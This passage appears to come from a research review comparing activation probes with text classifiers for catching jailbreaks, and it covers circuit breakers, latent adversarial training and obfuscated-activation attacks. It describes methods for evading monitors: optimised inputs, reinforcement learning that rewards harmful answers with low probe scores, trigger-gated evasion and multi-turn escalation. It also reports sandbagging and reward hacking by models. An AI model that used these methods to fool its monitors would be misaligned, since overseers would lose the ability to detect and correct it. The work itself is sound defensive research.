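*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) trained last-token probes for three models on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on held-out harmful requests placed inside jailbreak templates. These templates surround a request with role play, special instructions or other material. The table compares these probes with an alternative, described below, that reads the user's whole message.

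| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token: plain harmful requests caught | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Last token: same requests in templates caught | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Last token: harmless XSTest questions flagged | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Whole message: requests in templates caught | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Whole message: harmless XSTest questions flagged | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

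Larger probes didn't reliably help. When Doda made the probe's internal layer 16 times as wide, recall on the templates rose by 6 points for Llama and 1 for Mistral, but fell by 8 for OLMo.

Doda then ran the original probes on every token of the prompts they had missed. He could locate the original request inside the template in 279 of these prompts, and in all of them the probe gave a high score at the request and a low score at the last token. He concludes that the model's activations showed the harm, but only earlier in the prompt.

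His own data weaken that conclusion. When he judged each prompt by its highest score, the probes flagged every jailbreak but also every harmless XSTest question. A high score at the harmful request is therefore weak evidence, since all of these prompts had a high score somewhere.

The whole-message method looks at how activations change from token to token. Doda compressed each activation to 64 numbers and fitted two statistical models of sequences, one to plain harmful prompts and one to harmless prompts. A new message with T tokens gets the score:

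score = (log p(message | harmful) − log p(message | harmless)) / T

Here p is the probability that each statistical model assigns to the message's sequence of compressed activations. A positive score means the sequence looks more like those of harmful prompts. Dividing by T stops long messages from getting extreme scores just because they are long.

The method caught 652 of the 696 jailbreaks that the last-token probes had missed, while flagging fewer harmless questions. But the test had the same gap as CIFR, because Doda didn't put harmless requests in the jailbreak templates. His method may therefore partly detect the templates. He presents it as a way to diagnose probes, not as a finished monitor.

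He and colleagues also looked for evidence spread through the text. Their pooling rule averages the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows to keep a single technical term from triggering the monitor. They also penalized uneven scores in harmless training examples. The combined method raised recall at a 1% false positive rate by about 36% over earlier streaming probes. But the windows can overlap, so all eight can fit into 23 tokens, and the evidence may not come from different parts of a conversation. The method also helped much less on a general set of high-stakes conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the CBRN exchanges.

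The signal's strength also varied within each layer. A layer has two main parts, an attention step that brings in information from other tokens and a feed-forward step that processes each token separately. Most probes read the running total of these outputs across layers. For chemical weapons, He and colleagues improved detection by 7 to 12 percentage points by reading only the feed-forward outputs, as measured by a version of AUROC that emphasizes low false positive rates. For biological weapons, the attention outputs worked best in two of the three models. A probe's failure on the running total is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't represent the harm.

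### Waiting for the response

Some disguised requests, such as those hidden in code that Chua and colleagues tested, leave little to detect anywhere in the prompt. Once the model began to respond to these requests, its activations moved away from those of harmless prompts but formed a group separate from those of ordinary harmful responses. A threshold chosen on ordinary harmful responses could therefore be too high to catch the disguised requests.

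When a monitor runs also matters for encoded requests, because a model may do some of the decoding as it writes its response. If the response is encoded too, a text classifier that can't decode it gains nothing from seeing more of it, but a probe can still use the activations at each new token.

Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, proposes probing the first few response tokens and stopping the model if they look harmful. The method targets attacks in which the user supplies the opening words of the model's answer, where the prompt alone may give too little warning. In November 2026 he reported errors in his evaluation code and withdrew support for the original experimental results, so the method remains a proposal.

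## How probes and text classifiers score on the same tests

A fair comparison runs a probe and a text classifier on the same disguised requests, with thresholds that give similar false positive rates. Three company studies come close. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic and Kramár and colleagues at Google published the other two in January 2026.

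| | Cunningham, Peng and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues | Kramár and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Largest of a family of Claude 3 Sonnet models | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Harm to detect | Biological weapons | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks |
| Text the monitors read | Prompt | Prompt and response | Prompt |
| Probe's training data | About 70,000 synthetic prompts | Synthetic exchanges | 3,175 prompts, 1,969 of them harmful |
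| Text classifiers | Four smaller models, fine-tuned | Two smaller models, fine-tuned | Three Gemini models, given written instructions |
| Threshold | None: the score covers false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% | Refuses 0.1% of WildChat | Lowest weighted error on separate prompts |
| Disguises | Mechanical transformations and human testers' attacks | Human testers' attacks | Known jailbreaks, long padding, gradual escalation and narratives |

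### How large a classifier a probe can match

Larger text classifiers are usually more accurate but take more compute to run, so one way to rate a probe is by the size of the classifier it matches. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned four classifiers that use about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as the guarded model. They made about 4,000 test prompts by applying transformations, such as translation, ciphers and jailbreak templates, to a fixed set of dangerous biology questions. Some of these transformations also appeared in the training data. Another 2,500 prompts came from human testers who had been attacking monitors other than the ones tested here.

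A linear probe scored by its highest moving average performed between the 2% and 9% classifiers. A probe trained the same way but scored by a plain average over the whole prompt did worse than the 0.6% classifier. Changing the pooling therefore improved performance more than moving from the smallest classifier to the next one.

The researchers also retrained the last layer of the guarded model as a classifier. Like a probe, it used the guarded model's existing processing of the text, but it could learn more complicated patterns. It scored about as well as the 25% classifier while using roughly 4% as much compute as the guarded model. Its error on the synthetic training distribution was much higher than that of separate classifiers with similar test scores, so its performance carried over better to unfamiliar attacks. The researchers credit the larger underlying model for this. The result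 is some of the best evidence that a large model's activations help detect new disguises.

The test may overstate how well every monitor performs. It includes only those human testers' prompts whose answers an output classifier recognised as harmful, so it leaves out attacks that also disguised the answer well enough to fool that classifier. The smaller text classifiers might also have scored better with more training. The researchers trained each one on an amount of data proportional to its size, but a company that planned to run a small classifier on all its traffic would probably train it for longer.

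By January 2026, Anthropic had a linear probe that almost matched an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe, which used all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, with that classifier and another about a third of its size. On about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work was not in the training data, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks and did better than the smaller classifier. Probes that used fewer layers did worse.

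The 1.4% is an attack success rate, so the share of harmful answers that the probe missed may be higher. The researchers cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so the test doesn't cover very long prompts.

The probe flagged more harmless science requests than the text classifiers did. All the monitors refused 0.1% of WildChat, but those are general conversations, so equal refusal rates there don't guarantee equal rates for chemists and biologists. Raising the probe's threshold until it flagged no more harmless science requests than the Haiku classifier would let more attacks through, which could turn the near-tie into a clear loss for the probe.

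In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found a similar ranking for a broader target, conversations in which a model's words or actions could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They trained probes on one middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B, using conversations written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six datasets from other sources. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, comparable to that of text classifiers with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

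The text classifiers did better at low false positive rates. When 1% of low-stakes conversations were flagged, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best text classifier caught 55%. Llama 3.1 8B, given only written instructions, had a lower AUROC than the probe but caught more high-stakes conversations at this false positive rate.

Adding conversations from the test sources to the training data raised the probe's AUROC above that of Llama 3.3 70B used as a text classifier. As few as 32 examples helped noticeably. But McKenzie and colleagues didn't give the fine-tuned text classifiers the same extra examples, so the result shows that probes can adapt with little extra data, but not whether they adapt better than those classifiers. GPT-4o labeled the training and test conversations, so a monitor could score well by learning the particular way GPT-4o labels high stakes.

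### Changed surfaces and recast requests

Kramár and colleagues reported results for each kind of disguise separately. Their text classifiers were unusually strong. Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the guarded model and one of the classifiers, so that classifier could decode whatever the guarded model could. The comparison with it therefore leaves out the case where a probe should have its largest advantage, which is when the guarded model can decode a disguise that the classifier can't.

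The researchers chose each probe's threshold to minimize a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity requests. In a second version, they reduced the weight for missed attacks to 1, which gave a stricter threshold and fewer alarms. The table shows both versions of the selected probe, the two stronger text classifiers, and a linear probe that averages over the whole prompt.

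| | Selected probe | Selected probe, stricter threshold | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mean-pooled linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful texts missed** | | | | | |
| Plain requests | 8.58% | 16.71% | 8.58% | 16.01% | 13.69% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 7.67% | 8.74% | 10.64% | 70.48% |
| Long prompts | 3.03% | 9.96% | 6.06% | 13.42% | 99.13% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 26.25% | 39.38% | 13.51% | 20.85% | 63.32% |
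| Narratives | 42.46% | 69.61% | 20.65% | 33.87% | 47.56% |
| **Harmless texts flagged** | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.21% | 0.25% | 0.20% | 1.05% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 1.23% | 0.37% | 0.74% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Cybersecurity requests | 6.71% | 2.01% | 14.09% | 6.71% | 11.41% |
| Multi-turn cybersecurity conversations | 11.48% | 1.64% | 19.67% | 13.11% | 8.20% |

At its usual threshold, the selected probe missed about a quarter as many known jailbreaks as Flash and half as many long prompts, but about twice as many multi-turn attacks and narratives. Compared with Pro, the probe also missed fewer jailbreaks and long prompts and more multi-turn attacks and narratives, but the differences were smaller.

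A likely reason is that jailbreak suffixes and padding usually leave the harmful request in the text, often word for word, so a probe that detects short harmful passages can still find it. A narrative contains no such passage, so the possible uses of the answer have to be inferred from the story. Flash is instructed to look for harm, whereas the probe can use only what the model happens to infer while reading. This fits Tillman and Mossing's finding that probes improve when the prompt includes a question about harm, but Kramár and colleagues didn't test the explanation.

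The multi-turn result may simply reflect a shortage of training examples. The probe's training data contained only 41 of these conversations, which begin with harmless questions and gradually become malicious. More examples might have closed much of the gap.

The probe missed 8.58% of the plain requests but only 2.41% of the jailbreak prompts made from them, even though disguising a request shouldn't make it easier to detect. Flash missed almost the same share of both. The probe may have been reacting partly to the jailbreak text itself, and the extra tokens also gave its pooling rule more chances to find a high score. The test set has no harmless requests with the same jailbreak text added, so its results can't distinguish detection of harm from detection of jailbreaks.

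The mean-pooled linear probe missed 70.48% of known jailbreaks. When the researchers scored a linear probe by its highest moving average instead, it missed only 2.95%, but it flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn cybersecurity conversations. The mean-pooled probe's high miss rate may partly reflect poor training. The researchers acknowledge that their training procedure suited larger probes, and on unrelated tasks, such as classifying news stories, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for linear probes from earlier work.

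The narratives may also have been harder for some monitors to detect than for others. Gemini wrote each one without feedback, but the researchers had first refined its instructions with an automated search that rewarded narratives for both getting a harmful answer and getting past a monitor. If that monitor was a probe, the test would favour text classifiers.

McKenzie and colleagues found similar weaknesses with about 100 handwritten prompts. Their probe sometimes gave high-stakes requests lower scores when they used humour or described unethical acts in ethical-sounding language. Placing a high-stakes request after a low-stakes one could also lower the score. The word "emergency" caused a false alarm on a question about carrying a food delivery through an emergency exit, and removing the word stopped it. These examples show that tone and framing can mislead a probe, but they don't provide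 error rates or a comparison with text classifiers.

### How much depends on the false positive rates

The selected probe flagged about three times as many ordinary short prompts as Flash or Pro, so some of its lead came from flagging more prompts. At the stricter threshold, which removes this advantage, the probe still missed slightly fewer known jailbreaks than Flash, but it fell behind Flash on long prompts and missed more than three times as many narratives. It stayed ahead of Pro on known jailbreaks and long prompts.

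But this comparison is also unfair to the probe because Flash flagged 14% of harmless cybersecurity requests, while the probe at its stricter threshold flagged 2%. A monitor that readily flags anything about hacking will also catch many stories about hacking. The next table therefore pairs monitors that flagged similar shares of the harmless cybersecurity requests. The second probe in the table is a variant of the selected one with a different pooling rule, which adds up the highest score for each of its ten weightings.

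| Monitor | Harmless cybersecurity requests flagged | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Narratives missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.71% | 0.20% | 33.87% |
| Selected probe | 6.71% | 0.7% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.09% | 0.25% | 20.65% |
| Probe with different pooling | 12.75% | 0.5% | 22.97% |

The difference between Flash and the selected probe was 22 percentage points. Within these pairs, the text classifier scores 9 points higher than the probe in one and 2 points higher in the other, so most of the 22-point difference isn't a general weakness of probes. The text classifiers also raise fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts. The researchers didn't choose the second probe for their further experiments because its results varied more between training runs.

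Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker text classifier, flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, the same share as the selected probe. It missed 41.76% of the narratives and 27.41% of the multi-turn attacks, almost the same as the probe, but it missed far more of the known jailbreaks (10.64%) and long prompts (55.41%) than the probe did. It also flagged a quarter of the harmless cybersecurity requests. A company that can afford only a small text classifier would have done better with the probe.

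Some of these rates come from small test sets. The percentages for harmless cybersecurity requests fit a set of 149, of which the selected probe flagged 10 and Flash flagged 21. On long prompts, the percentages fit 7 misses for the probe and 14 for Flash out of 231, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. The narrative difference is much less likely to be due to chance, with 183 misses for the selected probe and 89 for Flash out of 431.

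Changing the wording of a classifier's written instructions is like changing its threshold. Kramár and colleagues tried nine sets of instructions. Some reduced missed attacks and others reduced false alarms, but none beat the original on both. Fomin found much larger differences when he used Llama 3.1 8B to detect injected instructions. Across four wordings, it caught between 11% and 93% of the injections and flagged between 0.5% and 18.9% of the harmless prompts. A comparison that reported only one of these wordings could make the model look much better or much worse than a probe.

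All of Kramár and colleagues' disguised prompts concern cyberattacks, where harmful requests closely resemble ordinary security work. The contrast between disguises that change a request's surface and those that recast it may be weaker in other areas. In Anthropic's January 2026 test, the human testers' attacks concerned CBRN weapons, and the probe nearly matched the Haiku classifier. Anthropic's testers have used metaphors and riddles as well as encodings, but the study doesn't report results for each kind of disguise.

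Fomin's results also show that recasting doesn't always favour text classifiers. One of his two jailbreak datasets, WildJailbreak, contains many requests set in role play or invented scenarios. At equal false positive rates, his probe caught about twice as many jailbreaks as Llama Guard 3. However, ProtectAI's Guard v2, a small text classifier built to detect injections, caught 73.6% of the jailbreaks while flagging 4.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 68% and 6.5% for his probe. Guard v2 caught none of the plain harmful requests, so it was probably reacting to the form of the jailbreaks.

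### Newer models and harmless disguised requests

A more recent paper, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026), tests both harmful and harmless requests disguised with new wording, persuasive framing and jailbreak-style wrappers. The company studies mostly leave out disguised harmless requests. Including them means that a monitor that simply flagged the disguise would raise many false alarms. The paper tests 38 monitors that read activations across 15 open models, including versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 4.

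Zhao and colleagues had found the Latent Guard method far better than Llama Guard 3 on persuasive requests. Mishra and colleagues compared it with a simple text classifier that counts words and word pairs and gives more weight to rarer ones. When trained on matched data, this classifier ranked harmful requests above harmless ones better than the original Latent Guard did in all 15 models. This may be partly because the original Latent Guard learns from only 200 prompts per model.

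Other probes that read the end of the user's instruction did better, performing about as well as text classifiers trained on the same examples. Those classifiers used sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a small separate model that summarize a text's meaning. The guarded model's activations therefore gave the probes no clear advantage over a much smaller model's summary of the same text. Probes reading at this position also failed to detect harmful requests that were framed persuasively. Zhao and colleagues' test didn't match false positive rates, which could explain why their results were more favourable.

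Mishra and colleagues also used each model's own refusals as a monitor, counting a refusal as an alarm. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused. Probes that read the last template token, just before the response, caught 44% of the harmful requests, compared with 32% for refusals. The difference can be written as:

gain = (1 − r) × a − r × (1 − f)

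Here r is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, f is the share of refused harmful requests that the probe catches, and a is the share of answered harmful requests that the probe catches. If r is 32% and f is 90%, the probe reaches 44% overall when a is only 22%. It would then miss 78% of the harmful requests that the model answered, which are the ones a monitor most needs to catch.

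The real gain was smaller than 12 points. The researchers identified refusals by searching for set phrases, so they counted some refusals worded differently as answers. A probe that detected these refusals received credit for catching attacks that had already failed.

To find out what the probes were detecting, Mishra and colleagues looked at requests that one model refused and another answered. At the last template token, each model's probe score tended to follow that model's own decision, so this position, though better for detection, was less useful as an independent check on the model. At the end of the instruction, scores were mostly independent of the decision, which supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

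These results are evidence against simple probes trained on small datasets. They are less informative about Anthropic's probe, which uses every layer and covers the response as well as the prompt, or Google's, which can find evidence anywhere in the prompt. The text classifiers trained on the same examples were also simple, and much weaker than a fine-tuned Claude Haiku.

Translation is a milder disguise, and it seems to only slightly reduce a probe's ability to rank high-stakes conversations above low-stakes ones. In a January 2026 student project replicating McKenzie and colleagues' work, Wiryadi translated the test conversations into Indonesian without retraining the probes. Average AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 for Gemma 3 12B. Wiryadi translated both high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, so the probes couldn't have scored well just by detecting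 Indonesian. But a stable AUROC doesn't guarantee good detection at a low false positive rate, as Aremu and colleagues' test on translated requests showed.

Probes have also done well on a different task, detecting AI agents that sabotage their own work. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on examples of falsehoods and tested them on agents in two simulated environments. The models included Kimi K3. The probes outperformed every text monitor that read only the agents' actions. An agent's activations also reflect its instructions and reasoning, so the probes had information that those text monitors lacked.

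## Can a model behave harmfully while its activations look harmless?

Most tests so far used disguises that weren't designed to evade the probe. A company that relies on a probe to stop people who do try to evade it has to assume that the model can't give a harmful answer without entering internal states that the probe detects. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the hope that harmful representations form a "compactly describable set".

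A small example shows how a model can behave harmfully while its activations look harmless to a probe. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the model gives a harmful answer whenever they add up to more than 4. A probe that uses only the first number and flags values above 3 will flag (5, 0) but miss (0, 5), although both lead to harmful answers. A probe that used the sum would flag both, but in a real model nobody knows the rule, and the probe's training texts cover only some of the activations that satisfy it.

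A model computes its next-token probabilities from its last activation, so two texts with identical activations there get identical probabilities. The activations behind a harmful answer must therefore differ at some point from those behind a harmless one. A probe trained in advance may not detect that difference, even though Youstra and colleagues found that harm is readable along a hundred directions.

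### Evidence for a bottleneck

The best evidence that harmful answers depend on a small part of a model comes from its weights, not its activations. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, researchers suppressed harmful answers by removing only 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. The models kept most of their general abilities, though they became worse at following instructions. Removing weights chosen using only malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so these harms depend on some of the same weights. Harmful answers were much more clearly separated from ordinary abilities in models that had gone through alignment training.

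*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) describes a similar narrowing, in which early layers detect whether a prompt is harmful, later layers pass on a signal, and a small set of neurons in the final layer acts as a gate between answering and refusing. A probe on those neurons might miss successful jailbreaks, as a probe on the refusal direction can.

Neither result shows that harmful answers come with activation patterns a probe can recognise. The pruning study shows that the weights are necessary for harmful answers, but not that they are the whole mechanism, and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the behaviour. The same small set of weights can also take part in many different activation patterns, which are what a probe has to recognise.

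### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) built a defence on the idea that a model uses the same internal representations to write a harmful answer whichever attack elicited it. If that is true, a developer can disrupt those representations through training without foreseeing each attack.

The method, called representation rerouting, uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful material. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous. If the model already refuses harmful requests, the retain set also includes examples of refusals. A model that refuses well may never enter the states it would use to write a harmful answer, so the researchers removed the requests from the harmful examples and kept the answers.

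They then made two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and the other gets a small number of extra trainable weights. Both copies read the same text, and training compares their activations, h(old) and h(new), at chosen layers. On harmful text, the error is the cosine similarity between the two, with negative values counted as zero:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h(old), h(new)))

On retained text, the error is the distance between them:

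retain loss = ‖h(old) − h(new)‖

If the old and new activations for a harmful text are both (3, 1), the rerouting loss is 1. Moving the new one to (−1, 3), at right angles to the old one, lowers the loss to 0. Moving it further, to (−3, −1), leaves the loss at 0. For an ordinary text, moving an activation from (2, 2) to (2, 3) adds a retain loss of 1, so training tends to leave it where it was.

The total error at step t of T combines the two:

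loss = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

Training therefore concentrates on the harmful texts at first and weights both sets equally by the end. When the finished model starts to write a harmful answer, its activations move away from the states that would normally lead to the rest of it, and the text becomes incoherent or turns into a refusal.

Zou and colleagues tested the method with direct requests and nine kinds of attack, none of which they had used in training.

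| | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Conversation quality (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (Open LLM) | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| WildChat prompts refused | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

Harmful answers fell by 87% for Mistral and 90% for Llama, and scores on the ability tests fell by less than 1%. The increase in refusals was a bigger drawback. Llama's refusal rate on WildChat almost tripled, rising by 4 percentage points, which is forty times the 0.1% that Anthropic allows for its classifiers.

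One of the researchers' own experiments is evidence against a single compact set. When they trained on one category of harm at a time, protection was strongest within that category, and it transferred less well from narrow categories such as cybercrime than from broad ones. The pruning study found much stronger transfer between harms, so the answer may depend on whether one intervenes on weights or activations.

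### Changing activations or reading them

A circuit breaker changes the model's activations, while a probe only reads them. The circuit breaker needs no threshold and adds no computation while the model runs, but developers can't adjust it without more training. It also doesn't report attacks, so detecting them requires a separate monitor.

Zou and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same training data. Their probes stopped the response if any token scored above a threshold. They set this threshold so that the probes refused about as many WildChat prompts as circuit breakers did. The table gives average attack success over five kinds of test.

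| Defence | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Small neural network as a probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.1% |

Circuit breakers had the best averages, though on Mistral the neural network did slightly better in two of the five tests. The test conditions favoured the probes, because the attackers didn't know about them and never tried to lower their scores. The two defences can work together, because a circuit breaker usually leaves an obvious mark on the activations when it triggers. A probe could detect that mark and use it to end the response with a clear refusal.

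Latent adversarial training also changes the model, but it trains the model against an opponent that works inside it. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, alternated two steps. An algorithm looks for a limited change δ to the activations that makes a harmful answer more likely, and training then adjusts the model's weights θ so that it refuses in spite of the change:

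δ* = the δ, no larger than ε, that minimises loss(harmful answer | h + δ)

θ = the weights that minimise loss(refusal | h + δ*)

Adversarial training on activations could protect a model against prompts nobody has written yet, because many different prompts may disturb the activations in similar ways. Llama 3 8B originally gave in to 48.8% of attacks that supplied the opening words of its answer. Refusal training cut this to 13.5%, and adding adversarial training on both activations and the model's input vectors cut it to 6.8%. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues could still find successful attack prompts by hand.

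### How circuit breakers fared later

These results were promising for 2024, but later tests were less favorable. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) soon reported a 100% attack success rate against circuit-broken models. The attacks require access to the model's internals, so the result matters for models that anyone can download and much less for a chat service.

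Circuit breakers have a weakness that ordinary users can exploit through conversations with several turns. Zou and colleagues had designed and tested them for single requests. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested the version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers on ten harmful goals that it refused when asked directly. Automated attacks that worked gradually toward the goal succeeded in 54.2% of attempts, only slightly less often than against the original model. The figure is approximate because the automated judge sometimes disagreed with the researchers about what counted as success.

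To find out why, Bullwinkel and colleagues studied five successful conversations they had checked by hand. Probes they trained on single-turn exchanges correctly classified more than 99% of tokens from new single-turn exchanges. They then took the final harmful answer from each conversation and varied how many earlier turns they included in the model's context. The probes generally classified fewer tokens of the same answer as harmful when the context included more turns. With the full conversation included, the answer's activations were closer to those of harmless text.

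The researchers suggest that no single turn looks harmful enough to move the model out of the region it uses for harmless conversation. This is the clearest case of harmful output with harmless-looking activations in which nobody was trying to fool a probe. It also shows a drawback of reading context, because the earlier turns made a harmful answer look harmless. A text classifier that read only the final answer would have scored it the same however long the conversation was.

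Five conversations is a small sample, and the probes' training data included no multi-turn conversations. Better training data might have fixed part of the problem.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) argues that circuit breakers and similar defences are weak because they focus on refusal instead of the model's representation of harm. This criticism fits steering along a refusal direction better than circuit breakers, which reroute the activations of harmful answers and put refusals in the retain set. It seems more likely that, as Bullwinkel and colleagues argue, the training examples didn't cover the states a model reaches in a long conversation.

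Newer interventions suggest that this approach can work against multi-turn attacks. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested learned changes to a model's weights or activations against gradual, adaptive attacks. Two versions raised the share of attacks that failed by about 15 and 30 percentage points compared with an undefended model. The better version was more than three times as effective as steering along a refusal direction, although both methods acted on every token.

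Rerouting has also held up well when used to hide a model's skills. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), the researchers trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover it without the password. A fixed change to the activations recovered 99% of the skill with a simple lock. When rerouting had reinforced the lock, the same method recovered none of it, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The model still had the skill, since it performed almost normally with the password. The researchers claim robustness only against the methods they tried and acknowledge that stronger attacks break circuit breakers.

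### Obfuscated activations

Bailey and colleagues define obfuscated activations formally. Let R(x) be the model's activations on an input x, and let D be a monitor that turns them into a score. The activations are obfuscated against D if:

D(R(x)) is low, although the behaviour that D is meant to detect is present

In their tests, "low" means below the threshold at which the monitor flags 1% of harmless texts. The definition covers both activations that an attacker deliberately shaped and ones that arise by accident, as in Bullwinkel and colleagues' conversations.

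Bailey and colleagues found that probes caught most ordinary jailbreaks, but that attacks designed to evade a probe could cut its recall from 100% to 0% while the model usually still gave harmful answers. The probe remained vulnerable after more than 70 rounds of retraining on the cases it missed. If only a few kinds of internal state led to harmful answers, that many rounds should have covered them. The result is strong evidence that the states that lead to harmful answers don't form a compact set that simple probes can learn, at least in the 8-billion-parameter model tested.

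The threat to a public service depends on what an attacker can see and change. The most damaging attacks required access to the model's internals. Attacks using ordinary text produced fewer harmful answers and only partly lowered the scores of probes that read the response, even though the attackers could see the monitor's exact score. Users of a chat service typically learn at most whether it blocked them. But Aremu and colleagues' search needed only a stand-in probe, so hiding the score doesn't fully protect the service.

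On a harder task, evading the probes also made the model perform worse. Most graders of harmful answers check whether the answer is relevant and specific, not whether it would work. Bailey and colleagues so used SQL, a language for querying databases, because they could run the code and check the result. A small Gemma model could still write SQL without triggering probes for SQL, but more of its code was wrong. The more layers the probes covered, the worse the code became. A model may have many ways to produce something that looks like SQL but fewer ways to write correct SQL.

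This gives a company a reason to read many layers, as Anthropic's probe does. The same loss of ability is less certain to protect against weapons instructions, because the experiment used a model with 2 billion parameters, and Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models lose less ability under jailbreaks.

Bailey and colleagues also tried, but failed, to make a model's activations nearly perpendicular to their usual values without changing its output. By the time the activations differed as much as those of two unrelated prompts, the text was mostly incoherent. So activations can vary a great deal without changing the behaviour, but there is a limit to how much.

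### Which probes held up under training

The attacker in these experiments mostly controlled the input. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) trained the model itself to evade the probe. It used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more common, and rewarded models for both harmful answers and low probe scores. The probes read only the response and stayed fixed during training. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each probe missed at a 1% false positive rate, with the average quality of the answers, on a scale of 1 to 5, in brackets.

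| Probe | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 59% (3.9) | 75% (2.8) | 82% (3.1) |
| Linear, maximum over tokens | 100% (1.0) | 6% (4.8) | 4% (5.0) |
| Attention | 2% (4.5) | 1% (1.1) | 2% (4.5) |

The 100% in the second row counts as a failed evasion because Gupta and Jenner require a quality of at least 2.5, and a score of 1.0 means that the model had stopped giving useful harmful answers. The only successful evasions in the table were against the mean-pooled probe. In a broader comparison on Llama 2, the pooling rule mattered more than whether the probe was linear or a small neural network. This agrees with Kramár and colleagues' results on long prompts.

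A model that had learned to evade one mean-pooled probe also evaded other probes it had never trained against, but not those that used attention or the maximum. The researchers also trained models to evade detection only when a secret trigger was present. A new probe trained on such a model without examples of the trigger still missed many triggered answers. Retraining a probe after the model changes therefore doesn't guarantee that it will find what the old one missed.

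Gupta and Jenner warn against drawing strong conclusions from the successes of the other probes. Training may have failed against them because it was too short or badly tuned, and someone who can retrain a model has stronger methods available than this one. The experiment is also weak evidence about prompt probes, because training a model on its responses gives it little control over its activations on the user's text.

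A model might also shift its scores without any training, by using feedback in the conversation. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) tested this in ten models. When the models could choose their own sentences, some moved their scores considerably, but no model moved its own scores significantly more than predicted from how well it wrote sentences for other models. They moved their scores by choosing suitable words, which an outside writer could also do. When the sentence was fixed, so that only the internal processing could vary, Gemma 4 31B and the 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 changed their scores significantly, but the other seven models did not. This is an early sign of a skill that could weaken probes, but a significant change may not be enough to bring a score below an alarm threshold.

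### Why developers avoid training against their monitors

When a model is under no pressure to hide harmful behaviour, that behaviour often leaves a recognisable trace in its activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a direction in the activations of open models that accompanies reward hacking. It also reports that probes caught cases missed by monitors that read the models' written reasoning. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. It proposes using the probes to pause training runs and to repair tasks that invite cheating.

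It might seem simpler to subtract points whenever the probe raises an alarm. The difficulty is that a model can avoid the penalty either by stopping the behaviour or by continuing it in a form the probe misses. Suppose cheating earns 1 extra point and an alarm costs 2. If the probe catches a share p of the cases, the average gain from cheating is:

gain = 1 − 2p

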